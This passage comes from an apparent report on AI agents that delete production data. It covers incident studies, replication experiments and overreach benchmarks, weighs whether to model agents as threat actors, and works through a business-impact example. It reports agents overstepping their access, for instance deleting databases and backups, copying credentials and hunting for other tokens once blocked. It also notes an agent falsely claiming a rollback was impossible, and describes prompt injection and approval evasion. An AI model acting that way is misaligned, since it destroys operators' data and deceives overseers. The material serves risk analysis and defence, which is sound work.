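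The two sets of reports cannot be added together because some incidents probably appear in both. Most of the reports that Zhong and colleagues collected came from GitHub, which also hosts the bug trackers that Al Hasan and Biswas used.

### What users blamed

Zhong and colleagues also sorted the causes in all 290 reports they had collected. They found a fault in the model in 168 reports, in the program around it in 218 and in the user's review in 105, with many reports counted more than once. The model's most common error was an action that did not match what the user wanted. One agent, trying to delete a file named "~", deleted the user's home folder instead, because "~" is also shorthand for that folder. In 56 reports, the model ignored instructions or no longer had them because they had dropped out of a long conversation. The faults in the user's review included 80 reports in which the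 user had switched off approvals or approved everything (developers call this "YOLO mode") and 31 in which the approval request did not make the command's effect clear.

The high count for the surrounding program needs some caution, for two reasons. Of the 290 reports, 83 describe weaknesses with no demonstrated harm, and such reports probably concern flaws in the product. The researchers also built a file system meant to fix these flaws.

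Al Hasan and Biswas put more of the blame on the model. They say it gave the user's constraints too little weight against the main task in 244 of their 547 cases, and treated a sensitive file like any other in 141. When they tried to separate the model's faults from the program's in a sample of 15 cases, they attributed nine to the model and six to the program, but the sample is too small to settle the question.

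Both studies infer causes from complaints, and neither tested a supposed cause by removing it to see whether the harm stopped. Some of the explanations that Al Hasan and Biswas quote come from the agent itself, such as an admission that it had been "taking shortcuts", and are no more trustworthy than the PocketOS agent's confession.

### Rebuilding incidents to test their causes

Wang and colleagues built ROGUE-AI, a system that rebuilds a reported incident offline with invented data and has current models do the task again. Language-model agents write the rebuild from the report, and a model from another vendor reviews it.

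The rebuilt version of the Replit incident shows how this happens. The agent's standing instructions declare a code freeze, and a user reports that the executive search in a demo application is broken. A text file in the project mentions that preview, test and production share one database, and the project's tests begin by recreating that database's table of executives. An agent that repairs the search and then runs the tests, as a careful programmer would, wipes 1,206 production records.

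Each rebuild has a matched control, a copy that should differ only in the hazard blamed for the incident. In the Replit control, the tests create their tables in a temporary database, while the request, code freeze and tools stay the same. After every session, ordinary code checks the database for missing records, so the result doesn't depend on the agent's account or another model's assessment.

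The comparison gives a simple measure. For a given model and a hazard H,

effect of H = P(harm when H is present) − P(harm when H is absent).

If the shared database caused the deletion, harm should be common in the incident copy and rare in the control. Before testing any model, Wang and colleagues also ran a scripted agent that behaved recklessly, and required it to cause harm in the incident copy and none in the control. Without this check, agents might have been unable to reach the hazard, or the control might have been dangerous for some other reason.

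They built 108 replications of 96 incidents. Five models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek ran each version three times. The table gives the share of incident sessions that ended in harm, for all replications and for some of the causes most relevant to production systems.

| Replications | GPT-5.6 Luna (OpenAI) | GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | Claude Sonnet 4.6 (Anthropic) | Gemini 3.5 Flash (Google) | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
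|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 108 | 18% | 25% | 19% | 31% | 33% |
| No attacker (48) | 20% | 24% | 26% | 31% | 29% |
| Wrong target (10) | 21% | 17% | 18% | 21% | 21% |
| Unchecked authority (19) | 32% | 43% | 29% | 44% | 43% |
| Explicit instruction disregarded (8) | 0% | 0% | 23% | 23% | 30% |
| Instructions planted in content (43) | 7% | 9% | 0% | 22% | 28% |

In the control sessions, the same model did the same job without the hazard blamed for the incident. Across all replications, at most 1% of these sessions ended in harm. GPT-5.6 Luna, for instance, caused harm in 64 of 357 incident sessions and in one of 549 control sessions. The blamed hazard therefore accounts for nearly all the harm in these replications.

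For every model, planted instructions led to harm less often than incidents without an attacker, though by only one percentage point for DeepSeek's. But another kind of attack, malicious tools and packages that users install in good faith, led to harm more often than any other cause, in 49% to 73% of sessions.

Wang and colleagues report reproducing the harm in 89% of the replications, but this figure includes later runs with older or weaker models and with revised rebuilds. In the main runs, at least one of the five current models caused the harm in 57 of the 108 replications (53%). Under a stricter test of whether the gap between incident and control could be due to chance, 32 of the blamed causes had clear support and 23 had weaker support.

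### How much depends on the model

On average, harm depended much more on which hazard an agent met than on which of the five models it was running. Differences between replications explained 75% of the variance in harm rates, and differences between models explained 2%. All five models did damage in 18 replications, none did in 51, and results were mixed in the other 39.

An average can hide large differences between models on one hazard. Across the five models, the Replit rebuild lost its production rows in about half of the incident sessions, but GPT-5.6 Luna left them intact in all 60 sessions when Wang and colleagues repeated that test. The 2% also applies only to five fairly recent models. Older or weaker models reproduced 23 incidents that none of the five did, so a much weaker model would probably make a bigger difference.

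When GPT-5.6 Luna was given the same situation repeatedly, it tended to do the same thing, which is useful for planning. In 30 further sessions each, it caused harm every time with a cleanup script that reached the home directory and every time with a recursive deletion that followed links out of its folder. It never caused harm in a rebuild where an agent deletes and recreates an environment, as Kiro did. Of the 208 harmful sessions that the authors examined closely, only 14 were explained by a rare slip in a situation where the model usually chose safely.

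If a company repeats a task that contains a hazard the model does not handle, the second run is likely to go wrong as well, so these failures are not random in the way that disk failures can be.

### Why the agents took the harmful step

To find out why those 208 sessions went wrong, Wang and colleagues stopped each one just before the first harmful step and asked the same model to choose its next step again. The model chose five times with nothing changed, then five times after each of several edits, which were tested separately. One edit removed the part of the task that asked for the harmful step, or the pressure to take it. Others stated the hazard in a tool's output, repeated a rule in the user's message, or removed text written by a third party.

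An edit counted as revealing a cause only if it at least halved the harm, the difference was statistically clear, and a neutral note of the same length reduced the harm less. With five choices on each side of the comparison, even a fall from four harmful choices to none would not pass this test, so the results may miss some real causes.

At least one edit passed in 118 of the 208 sessions. In 63 of those, removing the request for the step or the pressure behind it was enough. In 53, the agent had not seen the hazard, and stating it in a tool's output was enough. At least one of these explanations applied to 94 of the 118 sessions.

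A reconstruction of a file-loss incident helps to explain the second kind. A user's documents are stored in iCloud, Apple's online storage, and the local folder holds only empty placeholders. The agent copies the placeholders to a new folder, which looks like a successful copy, and then deletes the originals. GPT-5.6 Luna did this in 28 of 30 repeated sessions. It completed the sort of tidy-up the user wanted but did not detect that the copied files were empty.

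Agents sometimes cause damage even after reading information that shows the hazard. Wang and colleagues had a model read the transcripts of 164 harmful sessions by Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. In 64 of them, the agent had read such information before the harmful step. The agent's own text did not name the hazard before that step in any of the 164.

In another 42 of the 208 sessions, the model went ahead with the step in at least four of five repeats, and no edit halved the harm, not even stating the hazard immediately before the step. DeepSeek-V4-Flash accounted for 22 of these sessions and Gemini 3.5 Flash for 15, out of 49 harmful sessions each. GPT-5.6 Luna had none. Ignorance of the hazard only partly explains the harm from DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash, so a company using either model may need to do more than tell the agent about the hazard. In separate tests, however,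 a warning that named the hazard and its consequence lowered the harm for all five models.

In many of these sessions, a person given the same request and the same view of the system might have done the same thing. When a company's own agent deletes the wrong database, it is therefore often more useful to ask why the request led to the deletion, or why the hazard wasn't visible, than to ask what was wrong with the agent.

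### Limits of the replications

Wang and colleagues started from written accounts of incidents and used a fixed rule that favoured the best-documented ones. Each reconstructed incident contains a hazard that had already led an agent to cause harm, or that researchers had shown could do so. A 25% harm rate therefore applies to sessions that contain such a hazard, and these hazards are presumably much rarer on most working days.

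The rebuilds are also simulations. Their builders had to fill in details missing from the reports, such as the earlier conversation, and all five models ran in the same simple agent program (ten of the rebuilds also ran in commercial products, with similar results). Twelve rebuilds never produced the reported harm, including the cloud-operations versions of the Kiro and Terraform deletions, which are the closest to an agent administering a live system. The reports describe the harmful command but little of what led up to it, so these rebuilds may have failed to reproduce the harm because they were inaccurate.

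Some controls also differ in more than the one intended way. In seven replications, five of which had counted as clear support, no control passed the check for other differences. Results also depend on which model builds the replication. When another model rebuilt 11 incidents without seeing the first versions, the overall harm rates were close, at 11 of 30 sessions and 11 of 33, but the two versions gave the same result for only six of the 11 incidents. The general pattern is therefore more reliable than the verdict on any single case.

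### Overreach on ordinary tasks

Benchmarks use tasks designed by researchers instead of incidents from the news. *SNARE* (Qu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often coding agents go beyond what a harmless request allows. It counts an agent as overreaching if it changes files without authorisation or reads a file that the scenario marks as sensitive, even if it completes the task perfectly.

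In one scenario, the user asks for a script to move an old database to a new layout, and a nearby settings file holds production credentials. A compliant agent refers to the credentials by variable name. The four agents shown in the example copied the credentials themselves into the script, where anyone with access to the file could read them.

Qu and colleagues built the test by combining 24 kinds of overreach with common workflows, such as upgrades and cleanups, and different ways of expressing permission, from an explicit yes to an explicit no. Automatic checks reduced the combinations to 1,000 scenarios. They ran four coding agents with five models each, 500 times per pairing, and used fixed rules to detect forbidden actions and unexpected file changes.

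Overreach occurred in 19.51% of the 10,000 runs. The lowest rate was 4.8%, for Google's Gemini CLI running GPT-5.3-Codex, and the highest was 57.2%, for OpenHands running GLM-5. The agent program explained 56% of the variation between pairings, the model explained 21%, and the particular combination of the two explained the remaining 23%.

That is compatible with the 2% that Wang and colleagues attribute to the model, because the two experiments divided up different sources of variation. ROGUE-AI ran every model in the same agent program, so it could not detect an effect of the program, and most of its variation lay between incidents. SNARE averages over its scenarios and compares the pairings. Together, the results suggest that a company that replaces the model but keeps the same agent program and environment may change less than it expects.

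The 19.51% comes from tests that Qu and colleagues designed to provoke overreach, so it is not a typical rate. Every scenario contains a trap, and small additions to the prompt or the files push the agent towards it. A sampling method then directs runs to the combinations that have most often led the agent to overreach so far. Each of the 24 kinds got at least 15 of the 500 runs, which accounts for 360 of them, but even within a kind the method preferred wordings that had worked before. An earlier benchmark by the same group gave every pairing the same fixed scenarios, which makes comparison simpler, but the results still depend on which scenarios the researchers chose. Overreach is also much milder than the loss of a database, since reading one sensitive file is enough to count.

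### Why there is no rate per task

To know how often an agent will do damage, a company would have to multiply two quantities:

P(harm in a task) ≈ P(the task contains a hazard) × P(harm, given the hazard).

ROGUE-AI estimates the second quantity for hazards taken from incidents, and SNARE does something similar for designed traps. No one has measured the first across companies that use agents. The registries and the bug-tracker studies count harms but not the tasks the agents performed, so they provide neither quantity.

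The missing number, the share of tasks that contain a hazard, greatly affects how often a company should expect harm. Suppose an agent performs 500 tasks a week and does harm in a quarter of those that contain a hazard. If one task in 100 contains a hazard, the company should expect harm more than once a week. If one in 10,000 does, it should expect harm about once every 80 weeks. Both hazard rates are compatible with all the published evidence.

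A company's own history is limited evidence of how often its agents will cause damage. After n tasks without harm, a standard statistical rule puts the 95% upper limit on the rate of harmful events at about 3/n, provided that the tasks are independent and alike. After 1,000 harmless tasks, that limit is about three in a thousand, which at 200 tasks a week would mean an average of more than one harmful event a fortnight. Tasks are also rarely alike. Six months of editing web pages shows very little about what an agent will do when asked to free up disk space.

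A company can at least investigate the first quantity in its own systems. It can check whether its tests use the live database and whether the agent can read a file containing a production token. The answers will not give a precise probability, but they describe the company's own exposure, which a count of accidents elsewhere cannot do.

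## Should an agent that is trying to help be modelled as a threat actor?

A company that finds its agent can reach a production token still has to decide where the agent belongs in its risk assessment. The usual categories are attackers, careless staff and failing equipment. An agent resembles equipment because it is software the company runs, staff because it does an administrator's work, and attackers because it picks its own commands. The category matters because assessors judge the likelihood of an attack and of a disk failure differently, and companies buy different protection against each.

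Because nobody can observe a model's motives directly, this section counts an agent as trying to help if its actions serve the task as the agent interprets it. The PocketOS agent meets this definition because it deleted the production volume while apparently trying to clear a fault in staging.

### The four kinds of threat source

A widely used scheme comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American government's standards agency. It uses the term "threat source" broadly. The definition in the glossary entry NIST's *Threat Source* covers deliberate attacks and also any "situation and method that may accidentally trigger a vulnerability". An agent that deletes the wrong database is therefore a threat source, whatever it was trying to do. It is harder to say which kind, because NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* divides threat sources into four:

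- Adversarial sources are people, groups, organisations or states that seek to exploit an organisation's dependence on its computer systems. Privileged insiders are on this list.
- Accidental sources are people who make mistakes in their everyday work, including administrators.
- Structural sources are equipment, software and environmental controls that fail through ageing, exhausted resources or conditions outside their normal operating range.
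- Environmental sources are disasters, and failures of infrastructure such as power and telecommunications, that the organisation cannot control.

An agent doesn't fit any of these categories exactly. The adversarial and accidental categories describe people. The structural category includes software only when it has stopped working properly, and Claude Code was working normally when it ran the destroy command at DataTalks.Club. The environmental category might cover an outage at the model's vendor that stops an agent halfway through a database migration, but not a deletion that the agent requests.

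In this scheme, an administrator who wipes a server in revenge is a privileged insider and so an adversarial source, while one who wipes it by mistake is an accidental source. Both may type the same command with the same credential and cause the same loss, differing only in motive. Specialists in insider threats also distinguish malicious from unintentional insiders, and some taxonomies add people who do harm by failing to act. Agents can do harm that way too, for instance by deleting a file and not reporting it.

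That difference determines which form the assessor fills in. For an adversarial source, NIST has the assessor rate capability, intent and targeting, and estimate the likelihood from those ratings. For the other three kinds, the assessor rates only the range of effects and estimates the likelihood from past events or other data.

Neither form suits an agent. The scale for intent has no rating for a source without a hostile aim, since even at "very low" the adversary "seeks to usurp, disrupt, or deface" the organisation's resources. The form for accidents leaves out capability, which may be reasonable for a tired administrator, but an agent's capability affects whether it can find a token in an unrelated file and work out how to use it. This form also depends on data about past events, but the published incident collections do not provide a failure rate.

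The NIST guide allows one event to have several sources, which offers a way round the problem. In its example, a server may go offline because of an outside attack, a malicious administrator, an administrative error, a hardware fault or a power failure. A company can therefore enter "production database and backups deleted" once and list the agent under it in more than one role. The company then needs to know what to expect from the agent in each role.

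### Three models of the agent

In the simplest model, the agent is a component that fails at random, like a disk. It has an average failure rate, and its failures do not depend on the task or on what else has failed.

A second approach is to model the agent as a privileged insider who has valid access and does the assigned work, but sometimes chooses a harmful step by mistake.

The adversary model treats the agent as pursuing harm. The agent might do this because its own aims differ from the operator's, which is called misalignment, or because an outsider steers it through prompt injection.

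The models lead to different expectations:

| | Component that fails at random | Privileged insider who errs | Adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Spread evenly over the hours it runs | Clustered around risky tasks, and repeated when the task is repeated | When damage would be greatest, or when the agent reads planted instructions |
| Search for other credentials | None | Occasional, when the assigned access does not work | Deliberate and persistent |
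| Loss of data and backups together | A rare coincidence | Likely if one command or credential reaches both | An aim in itself |
| Response to a blocked step | Stops, or repeats the same request | Asks for help or tries a workaround | Changes its method or target, and may hide the attempt |

The replications by Wang and colleagues are evidence against randomly timed failures, because GPT-5.6 Luna tended to do the same thing each time it met the same hazard. A software bug also produces the same failure whenever the same conditions recur, so a component model based on bugs would fit better than one based on disk failures. The bug-based model would also fit the GPT-5.6 deletions, which OpenAI traced to one mishandled setting. The adversary model's prediction about timing has less support, because none of the incidents described earlier gives good reason to think that an agent waited for a damaging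 moment.

After a credential mismatch, the PocketOS agent looked for another password. A faulty component would not do that, but a human administrator might. Many people locked out of a system have borrowed a colleague's login to finish a job, so the search alone does not show that an agent is hostile.

The joint loss of data and backups is where the random-component model could mislead a planner most. Suppose a company has a 1% chance each year of losing its production database and a 1% chance of losing its backups. If the two losses are independent, the company multiplies the chances and expects to lose both about once in 10,000 years. But an agent may hold one credential that can delete both, and then the calculation is

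P(both lost) = P(database lost) × P(backups lost, given that the database is lost).

If deleting the database always deletes the backups too, the last term is 1 and the chance of losing both is 1% a year, a hundred times higher. At PocketOS and DataTalks.Club, the backups visible to the customer disappeared along with the data, and neither agent seems to have set out to remove them. An adversary would also look for copies kept elsewhere under other credentials, which a mistaken command would not normally affect.

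An agent's response to a blocked step is the hardest behaviour to assign to one model. NIST uses the term "threat shifting" for adversaries' reactions to safeguards, which may include delaying, choosing a target with weaker protection, adding resources or changing their method. More sophisticated adversaries tend to take the path of least resistance. NIST applies the term only to adversaries, but an agent can behave similarly without any hostile aim because its loop continues after a failed tool call. A "permission denied" message enters the prompt by the same route as a "file not found" message, and the model may handle both as problems to solve. An administrator would usually recognise "permission denied" as a possible sign that somebody wanted to keep them out.

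The erring-insider model fits most of the recorded deletions best, provided the company assumes that the insider improvises quickly and may not recognise a refusal as a warning. The adversary model suits cases where someone has planted instructions, and it also covers losses that a well-meaning agent would cause only by coincidence.

### The argument for the threat-actor model

People use "threat actor" loosely for a threat source that chooses its actions, and strictly for one that also intends harm. Official definitions do not always separate the two senses. The US Election Assistance Commission's glossary *Common Cybersecurity Terminology* (2017), following NIST, defines an "adversary" as a person or organisation that "conducts or has the intent to conduct detrimental activities". Read literally, this includes those who do harm without intending to, although the definition does not mention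 software.

The argument for modelling an agent as a threat actor can be set out in five premises:

1. A continuity plan has to cover any event that could stop an important process for longer than the business can tolerate, whatever caused it.
2. The most that an agent can destroy depends on its capability and access, not on its motive.
3. An agent chooses its own steps, and when one fails it may choose another that nobody foresaw.
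4. A company cannot establish in advance that all of these steps will be harmless, or that no outsider will steer the agent.
5. Only a model of the agent as a threat actor allows for all of this.

The conclusion is that a company should model the agent as a threat actor when planning for continuity. This relies mainly on premises 1 and 2, which together mean that continuity planning depends on capability and access, not motive.

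Premise 1 follows from the purpose of a business impact analysis. A company that can manage without invoices for 72 hours can do so whether a flood or an agent's deletion caused the loss. The premise is weaker once recovery begins. After a hostile intrusion, engineers have to look for hidden changes and stolen credentials before they can trust the restored system. After a mistaken deletion, they may only have to restore the data and block the command that removed it. A company that cannot tell which has happened should do the fuller check, which takes longer.

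Premise 2 is true as worded. A read-only credential stops a malicious deletion and a mistaken one equally well. *From Thinker to Society*, a survey of agent security by Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), describes how the same error can do much more damage as a system gains access. A hallucination, a false statement that a model generates, is only misinformation while the model produces nothing but text. Once the model can use tools, the hallucination can lead to an irreversible action, such as tampering with a file system.

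However, a company needs to know how likely a loss is, as well as "the most that an agent can destroy". In NIST's method, risk combines the harm an event would do with the likelihood that it will happen. An agent's access limits the harm, while its motive affects the likelihood. If two agents have the same account-wide token, they have the same blast radius, but one following an attacker's instructions is much more likely to delete the customer records than one doing routine maintenance. The central claim is therefore right about how bad the loss could be and how fast the company must recover, but it would be wrong if applied to how often the loss will occur.

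The PocketOS search for a token supports premise 3, and a small experiment by Goel (2026), in *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents*, adds some support. He gave an agent running GPT-5.1 five tools, including separate ones for reading and writing files and a command shell that could do much more. One task needed only the file tools, but the agent used the shell in four of the ten runs without added safeguards. Nothing had blocked the file tools, so the result is evidence that an agent may use more power than a task needs, not that it will work around an obstacle. The PocketOS case shows that an agent can also work around an obstacle, but not how often this happens.

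Premise 4 is strongest for an agent with a command shell and open-ended tasks. Such an agent can issue more commands than anyone could test, and all five models that Wang and colleagues tested did damage in some of the rebuilt incidents. The premise is weaker for an agent whose only tool restarts one named service, because engineers can examine nearly everything that tool can do. The danger from outsiders is also greater for an agent that reads customer emails, web pages or log files, where a stranger can leave text, than for one that reads only material the company has written.

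Premise 5 is the weakest. A model of an insider who makes mistakes can also include improvising steps, missing warnings and using a colleague's password, but it is then hard to distinguish from a model of a threat actor in the loose sense. A threat actor in the strict sense also pursues harm deliberately, including by removing backups and concealing evidence.

The argument supports the loose sense. A company should expect its agent to choose its own steps and find routes that nobody planned. It has less reason to assume that a particular agent is hostile. The strict sense is still useful for establishing the worst that could happen with the agent's access.

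### The objection that the agent is trying to help

An engineer who works with the agent every day might find even this conclusion misguided. The agent has no grudge and nothing to gain from deleting a database. Most of the real damage that Wang and colleagues catalogued involved no attacker, and a common cause was the agent acting on the wrong target. Calling such a program a threat actor misdescribes it and misdirects spending. The company will pay for tools to detect deception while its tests still run against the live database.

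The engineer could also argue that the label makes accidents more likely. A company tells an adversary as little as it can about where its valuable data is, but an agent that is trying to help needs to know which volume holds production data, which folder contains the only copy of a file and which script empties a table. If a security team hides these facts because it considers the agent a "threat", the agent lacks information that might have prevented an accidental deletion.

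This is a good objection to treating the agent as an enemy in every respect. It does not justify giving the agent wide access, because an agent can also do harm while pursuing its task. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) reports that an Australian man's request to his AI assistant to book a sold-out fitness class led to the country's first known autonomous AI hack. The request was harmless, and the assistant had no evident reason to act against anyone. This is a single case from a news report, and it involved a personal assistant rather than an operations agent. But an ordinary booking would have failed because the class was full, and an operations agent faces a similar situation when a step on a production system is blocked.

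The replications provide more systematic evidence. In about half of the harmful sessions that Wang and colleagues could explain, the agent did damage because it was asked or pressured to take the harmful step. It was carrying out its task, so a more obliging agent would not have been any safer.

The agents that broke into Hugging Face were also still working on their assigned evaluations, but they are a less direct comparison because OpenAI had tasked them with attacking computer systems.

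*OWASP ASI10*, a page by PointGuard AI, which sells security for agents, describes an agent whose goal is to reduce costs. It deletes the production backups because that is the most effective saving available. The page gives no details of a real case, but the scenario is plausible. Backup storage costs money every month and brings in no revenue, so if the goal is only to lower the bill, deleting the backups counts as success. The live service would keep running, so the company might not discover the loss until it next needed to restore something. A model based on mistakes might not cover this case, because the agent would have acted on the right target and achieved exactly what its goal specified.

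Attacks can also exploit an agent's helpfulness, as in prompt injection. Security engineers use the term "confused deputy" for a program that misuses its authority at the prompting of someone who has less. The program needs no hostile aim. It only has to carry out a request from the wrong person, so a program built to carry out requests is vulnerable to this kind of attack.

These replies leave three parts of the objection unanswered. The first is about deterrence. Companies deter malicious employees with the threat of dismissal or prosecution, and there is little reason to expect either to work on an agent. A rule in the prompt may change what the agent does, but as an instruction rather than through fear of punishment. Audit logs are still useful for finding out what happened, but planners should not expect an agent to behave better because it is being logged.

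Motive analysis also does not apply to an agent that is trying to help. NIST points out that knowing an attacker's intent and targets helps an organisation narrow down which events to consider, and an investigator of insider threats may look for resentment or debt. For a helpful agent, the planner can instead study the task and ask which destructive command would look like progress on it. A cost-cutting agent might delete backups and idle servers, one that has to make tests pass might reset a database, and one that has to free up disk space might remove an old volume. These scenarios are much more specific than a general fear of a rogue AI, and engineers can check each one.

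Information about hazards helps a well-meaning agent, and explicit warnings reduced the harm in tests by Wang and colleagues. The company should therefore tell the agent which database is live, even though it would not tell an intruder. But it should not rely on the warning alone, because the agent may still take the harmful step, and an attacker who steers the agent can use the same information. It is safest if the agent knows which database is live but has no credential that could delete it.

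### How published threat models classify agents

Published threat models also differ on how much an agent's motives matter. Goel, who works at Microsoft, calls agents "benign but fallible". In his model, agents follow their training and instructions but may misinterpret a request, make errors or be influenced by hostile text. He assumes the surrounding systems work as designed and attributes the basic fault to tools that give the agent more authority than it needs. The PocketOS case fits this model well, because Railway's interface did what a valid token allowed.

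Goel describes an agent as a combination of a model, its tools, the environment in which it runs and the authority available to it. Security risks arise when that authority exceeds the minimum for the task and passes into the tools. This condition does not depend on the model's aims, so the company can reduce the risk by narrowing the agent's authority, even if it wrongly assumes the agent is benign. Goel makes that assumption, but he also says that an enterprise agent can effectively act as an insider threat through credentials it has inherited. A team that starts from a benign agent has little reason to ask whether the agent might conceal what it has done.

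*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) leaves out the model's motives. It treats alignment as a separate problem and considers what happens when an agent, "whatever its internal behavior", has authority to use tools and change business records. Its seven threats include "approval evasion", in which a company requires approval for one named action and the agent reaches the same result through another. For example, if the rule covers only the command that deletes a volume, the agent might delete the project that contains it. This can happen even when the agent isn't trying to evade approval.

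Tallam also describes a threat in which a series of changes, each within the agent's authority, together alter a business process in a way nobody approved. Including this threat is useful for continuity planning because it can occur without a breach of permissions. The rest of the paper's threat model is closer to conventional security. Its adversaries are mainly malicious or compromised users, content, tools and other agents, and it excludes attacks that exhaust a system's resources. A continuity planner would have to add those attacks, along with mistakes such as choosing the wrong volume.

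*OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) lists "Rogue Agents" among the ten main security risks for agents. It associates the category with "misalignment, concealment, and self-directed action" and gives the Replit deletion as an example. That example is doubtful. Replit's agent falsely said that a rollback was impossible, but this could have been an error rather than concealment. Development and production also shared one database, so a mistake would explain the deletion just as well as a hidden aim would.

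Vendors define rogue agents differently. Snyk's *Rogue agents*, a training lesson, defines them as "malicious or compromised". Zealynx's *OWASP ASI10 Rogue Agents* says that an agent can be rogue without being malicious if it does something its operator did not want, even if its incentives encouraged exactly that behaviour. The PocketOS agent would probably be rogue under Zealynx's definition but not under Snyk's.

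Oso's *AI Agents Gone Rogue*, a vendor's list of incidents, uses "rogue" even more loosely. It includes the interruption caused by Amazon's Kiro, which Amazon attributed to a failure of user access control and not to AI autonomy. It also includes what most people would call a malfunction, in which an OpenClaw agent meant to automate a daily news digest sent its user and his wife more than 500 messages and spammed random contacts.

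A planner who records an incident only as "rogue" learns little about what to fix. OWASP's list has separate categories for tool misuse and for identity and privilege abuse. Sotiropoulos and colleagues describe the second as leaked credentials that let agents operate far beyond their intended scope, which fits PocketOS much better than "rogue" does.

The closest work to a worst-case model is a proposal in *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) for threat modelling of "AI self-attacks", in which an advanced system attacks the infrastructure that hosts it. Experts from industry, government and civil society, asked to rank work that would improve AI security, placed this proposal fifth for cost-effectiveness but not among the ten most important priorities. The ranking reflects expert opinion and does not show that such attacks are likely. Some authors disclose that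 they work for companies that sell testing or monitoring of AI systems, and independent reviewers checked the paper for bias.

An ordinary company can do a simple version of this exercise by listing every credential the agent holds or could find, assuming that somebody uses them to do as much damage as possible, and writing down what would be left. Its recovery plan can rely only on the copies of the data that would survive. The company doesn't have to decide whether that somebody is an attacker, a misaligned model or a helpful agent that has misread its task.

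## How is an agent entered in a business impact analysis?

A business impact analysis starts from the services a company cannot do without, so it does not automatically include an agent. The planner adds the agent by identifying which of those services its credentials could interrupt, and whether those credentials also give access to the copies needed for recovery.

ISO 22301, the international standard for continuity management, sets out much the same steps as the guide by Swanson and colleagues. According to *ISO 22301:2019 8.2.2*, The Art of Service's paraphrase of the relevant clause, a company states the minimum capacity at which each activity must resume and counts partners and suppliers among its dependencies. ISO's companion guide, *Security and resilience* (2021), known as ISO/TS 22317, describes the process in more detail.

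The ISO list of dependencies has an obvious place for an agent that helps to run a service. It has no obvious place for an agent that could delete the other items on the list. To cover both, a company can add some steps from threat modelling:

1. List the critical functions, with an RTO and an RPO for each.
2. List the credentials that each agent holds and those it could find.
3. Map what each credential could delete, change or stop.
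4. Mark every credential that reaches both live data and its backups.
5. Write the scenarios, including one in which the agent is unavailable.
6. Estimate the recovery time in each scenario and compare it with the RTO.

The following example and its figures are invented. A firm lets holidaymakers book cottages online. An AI agent looks after its servers and databases and does 200 tasks a day, such as restarting services, installing updates and freeing disk space.

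### The critical functions

The firm first asks its managers how long each function could stop. ISO warns that some people overstate their requirements and others understate them. A sales manager may say that bookings can never stop, so it is better to ask what the firm would lose after an hour, after four hours and after a day. The firm settles on these limits:

| Function | Maximum tolerable downtime | RTO | RPO |
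|---|---|---|---|
| Taking and looking up bookings | 8 hours | 4 hours | 1 hour |
| Paying cottage owners | 72 hours | 48 hours | 24 hours |
| Publishing new listings | 7 days | 5 days | 24 hours |

These limits are the same whatever causes the disruption.

### Mapping the blast radius

Next, an engineer lists the agent's credentials. The engineer should take their permissions from the cloud provider's records, because staff may remember why they created a token but not everything it can do, as happened at PocketOS. The engineer also searches for credentials in every place the agent can read, including settings files, scripts and the home folders of the people whose computers it uses.

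Many companies will not have such a list ready. APRA (2026), the Australian regulator of banks, insurers and pension funds, examined a group of large firms in late 2025 and found that they had not yet adapted their identity and access management systems to AI agents. A small firm is unlikely to be better prepared, though it has fewer credentials to check.

At the booking firm, the search turns up three:

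| Credential | How the agent gets it | Booking database | Backups of bookings | Owners' payment records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring token | Issued to it | Can read | No access | Can read |
| Maintenance token | Issued to it | Can delete | Can delete | No access |
| Deployment key | Stored in a settings file on a server it maintains | Can delete | Can delete | Can delete |

Mapping the credentials once is often not enough, because a credential may open a password store that contains another credential, or may have permission to create new ones. The engineer adds each newly found credential to the list and maps it too, until no new ones appear.

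Some of a credential's reach is indirect. Deleting a project may delete every database inside it, even if the credential has no separate permission to delete databases. Other programs may act on the agent's output. In a hypothetical example from the Australian Cyber Security Centre, other agents come to trust a purchasing agent's outputs, so an attacker who compromises a minor tool in its workflow can alter contracts and approve payments. The map should therefore include any system that carries out the agent's requests without checking them. It should also show whether the agent can delete the logs, because staff will need them to find out what went wrong.

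### When data and backups share a credential

The maintenance token can delete both the booking database and its backups. This creates the risk of a common-cause loss, in which one event destroys both the data and the copies needed to restore it.

Swanson and colleagues advise anyone choosing off-site storage to consider its distance from the main site and the probability that one disaster would affect both. But distance does not protect against an agent. If one credential can delete the contents of two data centres, both can be lost within seconds of each other, even if they are on different continents. For this kind of loss, a backup counts as off-site only if no credential within the agent's reach can delete it.

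If one credential can reach both production and the backup system, a company has no recovery point it can count on, because a single command could delete all its data. Druva, a company that sells backup services, gives the same warning but mistakenly says that the company's "real RPO" is zero. An RPO of zero is the strictest possible target, which allows no data loss.

### Writing the scenarios

A useful scenario states what starts the trouble, which credential the agent uses, what survives and how the company finds out. The booking firm writes five:

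- **Deletion with backups.** Asked to free disk space, the agent deletes the wrong volume with the maintenance token, and the backups disappear too.
- **Deletion without backups.** The agent makes the same mistake after the firm has moved its hourly backups to a separate account, so a copy less than an hour old survives.
- **Wrong data.** An update that the agent installed shifts the arrival dates of some bookings. Nobody notices for ten days, and the firm keeps its backups for only seven.
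- **Overload.** Somebody plants an instruction in a message that the agent reads, and the agent floods an internal system with work.
- **No agent.** The agent is unavailable for two days.

The overload scenario is adapted from Recorded Future's *Emerging Enterprise Security Risks of AI* (2026), in which an attacker hides an instruction to "optimize" a company's ticketing system. The agents split every ticket into smaller ones, the number of tickets rises a hundredfold, and the system fails, along with the business functions that depend on it. Recorded Future sells security services and describes no real case. The scenario is still worth including because the agents delete nothing, so a company that reviewed only the agents' destructive permissions would probably miss it.

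### Comparing recovery time with the RTO

Restoring a backup is only part of a recovery. The firm estimates

recovery time = time to notice + time to diagnose + time to restore + time to check.

Suppose the database is lost but the separate copy survives. Staff notice the failed website within half an hour, then take an hour to find the cause, an hour and a half to restore the copy and half an hour to check it. Recovery takes three and a half hours in total, within the four-hour RTO, and the copy is recent enough to meet the one-hour RPO.

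If the backups are gone as well, staff have to rebuild the bookings from payment records and emails. The firm estimates that this would take five days, but it can tolerate only eight hours of downtime. Staff could not work fast enough to close that gap, so the firm could meet the limit only if a copy of the bookings survived.

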